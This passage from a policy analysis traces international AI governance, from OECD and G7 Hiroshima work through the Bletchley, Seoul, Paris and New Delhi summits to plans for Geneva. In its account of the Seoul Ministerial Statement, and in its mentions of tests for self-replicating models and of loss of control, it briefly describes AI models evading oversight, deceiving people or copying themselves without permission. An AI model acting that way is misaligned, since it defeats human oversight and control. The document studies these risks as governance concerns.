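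The indicators were also the basis for a bolder paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all abilities, and one variant describes superintelligence. The paper gives no probabilities because the evidence did not rule out any of the four scenarios. It relied on information up to October 2025, and progress did not stall in 2026, so the first scenario already looks out of date.

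Delegations from nine governments, including India, Brazil and the UK, commented on the paper. According to the OECD, it also contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. However, under a notice at the front, the paper should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or of its or GPAI's members. The paper is not mainly about harm, and a labour ministry could use its scenarios to plan for unemployment as easily as a security ministry could use them to plan for loss of control.

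### The Hiroshima Process, step by step

The G7 addressed frontier risk more directly than the OECD. After the release of ChatGPT, G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima Process in 2023 to study generative AI, and by the end of October they had agreed an 11-action code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the code covers tests for biological threats and for models that can replicate themselves, as well as investment in safety research and cybersecurity. It also covers intellectual property and misinformation. The code was more specific about catastrophic risk than anything else the OECD and G7 governments had agreed by then.

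Companies had a large part in the origins of the G7's code. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the G7 "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration. This probably made the code easier for companies to accept, and it also means that they had already offered to meet many of its demands.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the Hiroshima AI code of conduct, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round,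 according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

Companies answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, describing how they identify and manage risks, report incidents and share information. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website without certifying that they are accurate. The reports are therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to say in public than of what they do.

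The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The total was the same more than a year after the launch, with the Center for AI and Digital Policy's tracker, *Hiroshima AI Process*, listing 25 organisations as of 4 May 2026.

The OECD itself, rather than an outside auditor, produced the main review of the answers in September 2025. It found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information to clients in their contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). This is roughly what one would expect, since the larger companies build the models that could do the most damage, but it does not show whether their assessments are good enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy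 follows the process from outside government, but it is not a wholly detached observer, because it belongs to the partners' community of the Friends Group, which supports the process.

The OECD reported that GPAI ministers who met in New Delhi in February 2026 wanted the framework to be more accessible and to attract more participants. A second version followed in May in response. The OECD (2026) presented it as a simpler process that would help small and medium-sized firms in particular, and aligned the questions with several other systems for managing risk. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, expected wider participation to "contribute to the adoption of AI". Organisations had until 1 September 2026 to submit reports for the next review.

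More reports from small firms would make the framework more representative of the AI industry, but they would add little to what governments know about catastrophic risk, because very few companies can afford to build frontier models. Governments would learn more about that risk from one detailed, verified report by a leading developer than from a hundred by firms that use its models. The shorter form does make sense for spreading good habits among businesses, which seems to have become a larger part of the aim by 2026.

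### What G7 leaders wrote in 2025 and 2026

G7 leaders and ministers mostly welcomed AI before 2023. Kraus traces their statements from 2016 and finds that they strongly emphasized growth and other benefits and gave some attention to bias, privacy and misuse. Warnings became prominent in 2023 and continued in 2024, when Pope Francis used the leaders' summit in Italy to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

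In June 2025, at their summit in Alberta, Canada, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus notes that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders promised to speed up the adoption of AI, help small businesses use it and meet its demand for energy. They were most concerned that AI would strain power grids and that some people would be excluded from its benefits. They did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats, although the code their governments had agreed less than two years earlier explicitly covered biological threats.

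Kraus calls this a "significant pivot", which is fair for the leaders' texts. It is less true of the G7's work as a whole, because companies had filed their first reports under the Hiroshima framework only weeks before. By then, G7 leaders and officials were working on different subjects.

The word "safety" returned to the G7's texts a year later with a different meaning. At Évian in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, which deals with harm that is already happening. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The concerns of 2023 had not come back, although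 a count of the word "safety" in the two years' texts would suggest that they had.

The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues observe, although the OECD had released the new version of the Hiroshima framework only weeks earlier, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The omission is more striking because France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure.

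### Does it matter if leaders do not use the work?

The changes at the OECD are a clear case of layering, as Mahoney and Thelen's theory would predict. Governments kept the original principles on growth, rights and transparency and added a shutdown clause. Staff and experts added studies of AGI and thresholds while continuing their work on jobs and skills. The Hiroshima framework may be starting to change in another way. It still follows a code written for developers of advanced AI, but the OECD increasingly offers it to businesses of every size, which is a mild form of conversion.

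The G7 leaders' statements don't fit either type. Each host writes a new text with its guests, so nothing from earlier statements has to be kept. Attention to catastrophic risk in the statements rose in 2023 and had mostly disappeared by 2025.

This arguably matters little, because the OECD has usually influenced policy through officials and legislators rather than communiqués. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use its definition of an AI system, and the US standards agency used its scheme for classifying systems. None of this required national leaders to mention the OECD at a summit. Work on shutdown or thresholds could spread in the same way, and the scenarios paper has already reached the International AI Safety Report.

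The comparison with the definition is limited. Legislators needed a definition and could borrow one with almost no effort. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their models, and prove that they can, would cost companies money and might delay a release. Someone with authority would have to insist on it, and OECD staff don't have that authority.

The Hiroshima framework's main weakness on catastrophic risk is that it has no one who checks companies' answers and can demand changes when they are inadequate. The G7's leaders could at least have asked for such checks at Évian, where they had lunch with executives from some of the companies that had filed reports. Recruitment is a lesser problem, because several of the most important American developers had already taken part. The framework did not grow between the first round and May 2026, but that does not prove that leaders' silence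 put companies off. The form may have been too long, which appears to be the OECD's own diagnosis.

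## How did catastrophic risk reach the agenda at Bletchley and Seoul?

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that put growth first and called it "premature" to regulate large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Eight months later it hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park to discuss whether such models could cause a catastrophe.

### The warnings of spring 2023

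*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes what happened in between. The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that attended the summit, so they are well informed but not detached. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

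Those three executives also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street that May. It isn't clear who proposed a summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives argued that Britain could lead one. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks, then invited them to a summit his government was already planning. TIME's sources may not remember the meeting exactly, because they also recall Sunak asking the executives why they had signed the extinction statement, which came out about a week later. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on AI ethics in 2018.

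Sunak sought President Biden's backing for the summit during a visit to Washington in June (BNN Bloomberg, 2023) and announced it that month. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", both to respond to the danger and to bring Britain influence and jobs. He also put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce, which the government had set up largely to build Britain's own AI capabilities, and turned its focus to safety.

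In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and warned that people could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on AI's risks, a global panel of experts and closer work with companies on testing. He didn't want new laws, arguing that governments could not write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand.

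### A narrow scope and a short guest list

The official reason for leaving out bias, misinformation and job losses was that other bodies were already dealing with them. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, gave another reason in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected developers to invest 10 to 100 times as much in models released in 2024. Their makers could not predict what these models could do, and almost anyone would be able to use them. This is a good argument for holding a summit on frontier AI quickly, but it does not justify leaving out everything else.

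Clifford attributed the limit of about 100 people partly to the small venue. Places were to be split roughly equally among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry organisations on the list had their headquarters in the US. The UK Government also listed 46 academic and civil-society organisations. They ranged from the Future of Life Institute to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but included no trade unions.

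China was the most contentious guest. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. The Chinese government accepted, and Alibaba and Tencent were also on the guest list. But the organisers had planned from the start to hold one session without China, on the second day, for governments that already cooperated on security. Clifford told the committee that they did this because Western and Chinese AI companies didn't serve each other's markets and intrusive safety testing required governments that trusted one another, not because of a quarrel.

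### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including the United States and China recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They attributed this potential to misuse and failures of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Clifford admitted that the organisers had to keep the text fairly general, and even the definition of frontier AI had been in dispute.

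The discussions went further than the declaration. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. They thought governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development. The UK published these conclusions as the chairs' summaries, so they do not show that any government supported a pause.

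Governments, including China's, also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and each participating country could nominate an expert to an advisory panel. The report was to summarise existing research without making recommendations. Sunak and Clifford both compared the project to the IPCC. Journalists had made the same comparison about the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018. Unlike that panel, the new project had a chair, a secretariat and a deadline six months away.

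The testing agreement was less definite than the organisers made it sound. Clifford called it a "landmark" and said nine developers would let governments test their next models before release. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK Government's record of the closed session, ten countries and the EU recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release, but did not settle what would happen if one failed. Clifford conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

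After the May meeting, British officials asked the three companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, which showed Britain how little leverage it had. The officials then decided that they could run their tests through a chat interface, according to TIME. Clifford later told the committee that Britain did not need the weights and so was not asking for them, but he did not mention that it had asked before. Britain still set up an institution for testing by turning its taskforce into the first AI safety institute, which had about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time.

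Participants left several harder ideas for later summits. Some suggested making voluntary promises legally binding, and others suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records proposals to test models during training and to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit's results limited in focus but at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. This seems fair if Bletchley is counted as the start of a process.

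### "Felt in the here and now"

On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and several trade union confederations, criticised its scope in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarises their complaints. They objected to a "closed door event" about remote risks from systems whose makers were trying to influence regulation. They argued that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when they lost a job because of an algorithm or a lender profiled them unfairly.

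Some summit attendees agreed. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), a group of them pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms. They called themselves "a limited few" and asked governments to include more voices, particularly from outside the Global North. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak warned leaders and executives that they risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of companies. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) noted that work was not on the formal agenda.

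These critics wanted laws that required independent testing at every stage, legal liability, and regulators who could impose penalties. Such laws would have restricted OpenAI and Google more than anything Sunak proposed, so the critics and organisers had more in common than the argument over "present" and "future" harms suggests. They differed most over whether companies could be trusted to cooperate voluntarily and who should take part in the discussions.

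The organisers made several replies:

- On the choice of risks, the technology secretary, Donelan, in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, acknowledged that nobody knew whether some of the threats would materialise, but thought that doing nothing was the greatest risk of all.
- On present harms, Clifford told the committee that bias was a safety risk too and that one roundtable had covered it. Participants there saw a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.
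- On the guest list, Donelan pointed to the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit, as a way for wider society to be heard. The government had also held four official workshops beforehand.
- On the countries missing, Clifford said that those attending covered a majority of the world's population and economy.

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, defended the summit, arguing that "the alternative was nothing". Martin was probably right that a broader summit could not have been organised in five months, and a meeting about every harm from AI might not have produced a testing agreement. Clifford's reply about bias is weaker, because he described a wider summit than the one the government had advertised, and the government's introduction had put bias outside the summit's focus.

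The organisers' answer on participation was even weaker. The small venue explains why attendance was limited, but not why 40 industry bodies were admitted and no unions. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to attend, and including China and India does not make up for the absence of many smaller states.

The criticism had some effect even during the summit. Participants asked governments to tackle existing harms with the same urgency as frontier risks, and Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Clifford named the place of the Global South as one of the big questions the summit had left open.

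### What was agreed in Seoul

A member of the Commons committee asked Clifford whether the next summits, in South Korea and France, would also be about safety. "It will be for the hosts," Clifford answered. Britain had pitched them as safety summits and the hosts had accepted on that basis, but no charter bound them to it. South Korea held its summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The official name, the AI Seoul Summit, did not include the word "safety".

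At Seoul, developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most concrete safety promises up to that point. They promised to follow safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their strongest models tolerable, and to publish those frameworks by the next summit, in France.

The frameworks depend on risk thresholds, the levels at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably block such help. The company then has to test for that ability and act on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, as Ritchie and colleagues note, so the commitments mattered most for companies that did not. The weakness of the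 commitments was that each company would choose its own thresholds, so a lax developer could set them so high that it never had to stop.

In their statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk and define which capabilities could pose such risks. Common thresholds would have given outsiders a standard for judging company frameworks. But the ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the French summit, and did not commit to adopting them.

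The Seoul Ministerial Statement was more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley Declaration had been. One paragraph covers models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. This describes loss of control much more clearly than Bletchley's phrase "unintended issues of control".

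| Text | Who backed it | Main content | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Recognises possible catastrophic harm | Endorsed |
| State of the Science report | The same governments | Shared review of the evidence | Took part |
| Bletchley testing statement | 10 countries, the EU and nine developers | Government testing before and after release | Not invited |
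| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | The same 10 countries and the EU | Three joint goals; a network for safety science | Not a signatory |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to identify risk thresholds | Attended but did not endorse |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Leading developers | Safety frameworks by the next summit | Zhipu AI signed |

The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating countries, all of which endorsed the ministers' statement except China. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are on neither the list of participants nor the list of endorsers, and may not have attended. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the ministers' statement but were not among the original Bletchley signatories. China's absence from the statement mattered more than the others, because any threshold agreed without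 it would not apply to one of the few countries that build frontier models. Zhipu's signature made up for a little of this, but it committed only the company.

The third safety result was an agreement to link the new AI safety institutes. In the Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network, through which the institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and design tests together. Four months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described the network and the summits as first steps towards an international agency that could check whether countries and companies followed safety rules, as nuclear inspectors do. Governments had agreed to nothing close to such an agency, but in 2024 their agreements could still be read as a start.

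### Did the change of agenda begin in Seoul?

The agenda widened beyond safety in Seoul. Leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals", and ministers gave each its own section in their statement. Under innovation they promised small firms and universities better access to AI resources, and encouraged the use of low-power chips. Under inclusivity they promised to support digital literacy and help developing countries build AI skills. Governments at Bletchley had looked ahead to "future international AI Safety Summits", but in Seoul they praised "AI Summit dialogues" and looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France.

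The other two goals were not new, though. Governments had written about development and the digital divide at Bletchley, and critics had spent the autumn asking for more attention to both. Britain designed the narrower Bletchley summit and co-chaired the broader one in Seoul, so South Korea alone can't explain the change. Seoul's threshold promises, company frameworks and institute network also went further on safety than what Bletchley had produced. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this was layering, since governments added goals and kept the original one.

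The agenda that governments set at Bletchley was entirely about frontier risk, so a later host who ignored that risk would have been abandoning the project. After Seoul, a host could devote a summit to innovation and inclusivity and still claim to be continuing its predecessors' work. Seoul's safety promises were especially vulnerable to such a shift, because the companies' frameworks and the ministers' proposals on thresholds were both due by a summit in France that no longer had "safety" in its name.

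## What changed at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

France and India hosted the two summits after Seoul. Governments have no formal way of choosing a host. UVEK's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers on Switzerland's own bid from the Swiss ministry responsible for communications, describes an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, in which the current host has the most say over who hosts next.

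### Five workstreams and a great deal of money

The French organisers divided the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 into five workstreams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. They had chosen these by the autumn of 2024, before Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November, so the broad agenda was not a concession to his administration.

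Frontier risk would have fitted best under trust, but the main programme had little room for it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes where it was discussed instead. Side meetings that participants had hastily organised in hotels around the city covered companies' safety frameworks, which were due by this summit, and evidence of new security threats. The newly released International AI Safety Report, which governments had agreed at Bletchley to support, was discussed in a back room.

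The Paris summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The opening speaker said much the same about existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of present harms was "notably muted" too. The civil-society groups that had objected to Bletchley's narrow scope therefore got a wider agenda in Paris without getting much more attention to the harms they cared about.

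Investment received far more attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. UVEK recalls the US, the EU, India, Canada and France outbidding one another with promises in the hundreds of billions. Macron's figure was about 900 times the £100 million of public money that Britain had given its AI taskforce in 2023, although the French sum was mostly private capital.

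Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the Paris summit with Macron and announced that India would host the next one. Few other leaders from developing countries came.

### The leaked statement

Transformer published a draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January, in the week before the meeting. Its title was "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and it had six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability and good conditions for innovation. The practical results corresponded fairly closely to the workstreams:

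| Workstream | Main result in the statement |
|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | A platform and incubator for public and open AI projects |
| Future of work | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Support for innovation without too much market concentration |
| Trust in AI | More work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" |
| Global governance | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue |

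The draft also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. On safety, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention misuse for weapons or loss of control. The draft did not include the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul, or set a new date for them.

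The final statement was almost the same as the draft. Around 60 governments and organisations endorsed it, including China, India, Canada, Japan and the EU. The United States, Britain and several other countries that had taken part since Bletchley did not.

### Why the US and Britain did not sign

On the second day of the Paris summit, J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. He attacked countries that wanted to impose regulation he considered burdensome, presented the US as the partner of choice for countries that wanted AI, and promised to defend American leadership in it.

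The speech explained American policy but was a weaker explanation for the refusal to sign, because the statement contained no regulation and its few words on safety praised earlier summits where the US had signed similar texts. RUSI's commentary reports wide speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion, which Transformer had identified as a problem when it published the draft. *The Times* reported during the summit that the US had also insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

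If that report is right, France met only one of the three American demands. The final text still covered sustainability and the UN at some length, but it did not mention existential risk. The draft of 30 January had also left out existential risk, and the French organisers had shown little interest in the subject. However, Trump had taken office ten days before that date, so the US could already have made its demand, and it is unclear from the draft who wanted the subject left out.

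Britain's stated reasons were that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". This came close to complaining that France had dropped the subject of the Bletchley summit. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, was still warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

Some people understandably suspected that Britain was simply following the US. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. But he also thought the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, which was a good reason for Britain to refuse regardless of what the Americans did. Britain could have had both motives, and the public record does not show how much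 each one counted.

### Reactions to Paris

Safety researchers and campaigners were dismayed. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a "wasted opportunity" that was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that France had cut out discussion of risk altogether, which was worse than giving it a low priority, and admitted underestimating how quickly governments' priorities were changing. But Ó hÉigeartaigh credited France with bringing American and Chinese participants to the same meeting, where Chinese experts called for cooperation on AI risk.

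Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. He had said the previous month that human-level AI might arrive by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put artificial general intelligence three to five years away. The statement did not discuss either possibility. Company heads had an obvious interest in saying that their products would soon be very powerful, but governments that doubted these forecasts could have said so in the statement or asked the new UN panel to examine them.

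Nicolas Moës, who heads The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was more positive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but still wanted stronger international work against systemic risks. The public-interest platform's backers launched it during the summit as Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million.

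Swiss ministers, who wanted to host a summit, were more enthusiastic. In June 2025 they told their colleagues in government that Paris had taken the series to a new level, and that it now focused on AI's opportunities in medicine, farming and climate policy. They also noted that France had used the summit to present itself as a centre of innovation. UVEK's papers list a similar benefit first among the reasons for holding a summit in Geneva.

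### India opens the doors

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series to take place in a developing country. India organised it around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, which it called "chakras". The agenda was broad, with groups on skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic development.

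Abhishek Singh, who ran India's national AI programme and was one of the summit's lead organisers, described the goals differently in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the summit. He gave three: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world", and giving poorer countries access to computing power, data and algorithms. A UN agency could share the first and third aims, but the second was openly trade promotion.

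Brazil and Japan co-chaired the safety group, whose tasks were a "trusted AI commons" (a shared collection of tools for testing models and reducing bias) and a global governance framework. The organisers gave few details about the framework. Singh said the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table", which was more than Bouverot had offered in Paris.

But Singh also argued that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "the worst has not come true" in the two years since. That no catastrophe has happened yet is weak evidence about the risk of one, because the people who raised it at Bletchley were mostly worried about models that did not yet exist. A week before the interview appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Singh accepted that risks remained and gave the example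 of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The recorded attendance at New Delhi was 600,000, although Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000. The higher figure may count people once for each day they attended. Even the lower figure is 2,000 times the attendance at Bletchley. The visitors included thousands of young engineers. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the government had opened the event so that more people could hear leading thinkers on AI. The Brookings commentary, written by participants, describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

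### A declaration that the Americans endorsed

The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Governments wrote that the wide adoption of AI had "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". They described secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. In that sentence, safety is a condition for adoption, whereas in 2023 many of the same governments had endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm.

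Brookings confirms that the US endorsed the declaration, along with China, the EU and every G7 country. Britain and the US had both declined to sign the Paris declaration. Michael Kratsios, who in 2020 had taken credit for keeping GPAI away from policy, was now the White House's science and technology director and took the lead in presenting the US position in New Delhi. He said the US would "totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration was compatible with that position because its frameworks were voluntary and non-binding.

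Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. This only partly fits the two summits, because the Paris statement was also voluntary. The two texts did differ on the subjects the Americans had reportedly objected to in 2025, but how much those objections contributed to the change is a separate question.

Kratsios also offered American chips, cloud services and models to the many governments that wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI systems on which their countries rely. The Commerce Department would help partner countries combine their own leading AI firms with American technology. A new US Tech Corps, inside the Peace Corps, would help them use it, and several American agencies would help to finance the purchases. Countries that accept the offer would still depend on American suppliers. Brookings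 researchers had argued that full self-sufficiency in AI was out of reach for most countries, and they welcomed the more flexible offer.

Company promises changed in the same way. Before the New Delhi summit, Singh was trying to persuade frontier developers to share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan training for workers. Anthropic already published such data. At the summit, Indian and foreign developers signed voluntary commitments to publish aggregated usage data and to improve how they test models in different languages and settings.

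These promises could help governments see which jobs people are handing to AI and prepare for unemployment. They could also make models safer in languages other than English, such as Hindi. But developers had promised at Seoul to set limits on severe risks and keep to them, and the New Delhi commitments added nothing comparable.

### Where safety was still under discussion

Safety received more attention in New Delhi than in Paris, mainly outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which covered AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and safety commitments tied to thresholds. An OECD panel discussed a new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and other organisations held their own sessions, where speakers described the difficulty of testing models that were becoming too capable for the available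 benchmarks.

Researchers from developing countries also planned to use the summit to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety. One of them, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included expertise or experience from the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society agreed that this was a flaw. Both wanted more countries to be able to work on frontier risk, not for governments to forget about it. The larger summit may have helped with this, though its declaration doesn't show it.

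Others worried that the summit was too broad. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley" and said that a good consultant would tell India to push one subject, perhaps two. Lucia Velasco, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, doubted that an AI superpower had any reason to discuss national security with countries far behind it, and favoured a smaller forum on the most advanced models. Singh denied that the summit lacked focus and called its agenda "wide and comprehensive".

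One international governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, judged the summits by a lower standard. The expert thought it mattered most that they continued, because after a disaster governments would be grateful to have a meeting already in place.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI, and Hassabis called for urgent research into the threats. The two executives' warnings about AI were more specific than anything in the governments' declaration, whereas at Bletchley ministers and executives had broadly agreed on what the meeting was about.

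### Geneva, June 2027

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). The Swiss had worked towards this since first expressing interest at Bletchley, and by late 2025 they had rivals. Their draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including a reception at Davos, a stand in New Delhi and travel. They also co-chaired one of India's working groups.

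UVEK's papers show that the ministers wanted to promote Switzerland as a place for AI research and business, encourage small Swiss firms to use AI, and present the country as a bridge between rival powers. They also feared that the UN's headquarters in New York would take over digital policy from Geneva. Their first proposal listed unequal access to computing power, discrimination, opaque decisions and misuse of sensitive data as risks, but not loss of control.

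The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. In August 2026 the Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's government, chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities:

- AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all;
- trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

Switzerland appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the CERN laboratory in Geneva from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She will help shape the programme and bring in governments and other participants. Her experience running an international laboratory makes her a natural choice if the Swiss want joint technical work, though the Federal Council has not yet announced any.

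The main event in Geneva will cost around CHF 6 million. By Swiss estimates, Britain spent about CHF 43 million on Bletchley and France €13 million on Paris before security. Geneva is cheaper partly because it already has conference facilities and because the Swiss planned a meeting of ministers, who need less protection than presidents. The draft budget of December 2025 set aside about CHF 85,000 for meetings of the working groups preparing the summit's content and CHF 575,000 for publicity and branding. These two figures exaggerate the difference, because the budget left out officials' time, but they give an idea of what the organisers planned to spend money on.

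Sponsors will pay part of the summit's costs. The Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. However, under the terms in UVEK's papers, a sponsor that gives CHF 250,000 or more receives a place on a panel in the official programme. The promise can still hold if sponsors have no part in negotiating the final text, but a panel place gives them some influence over what participants hear.

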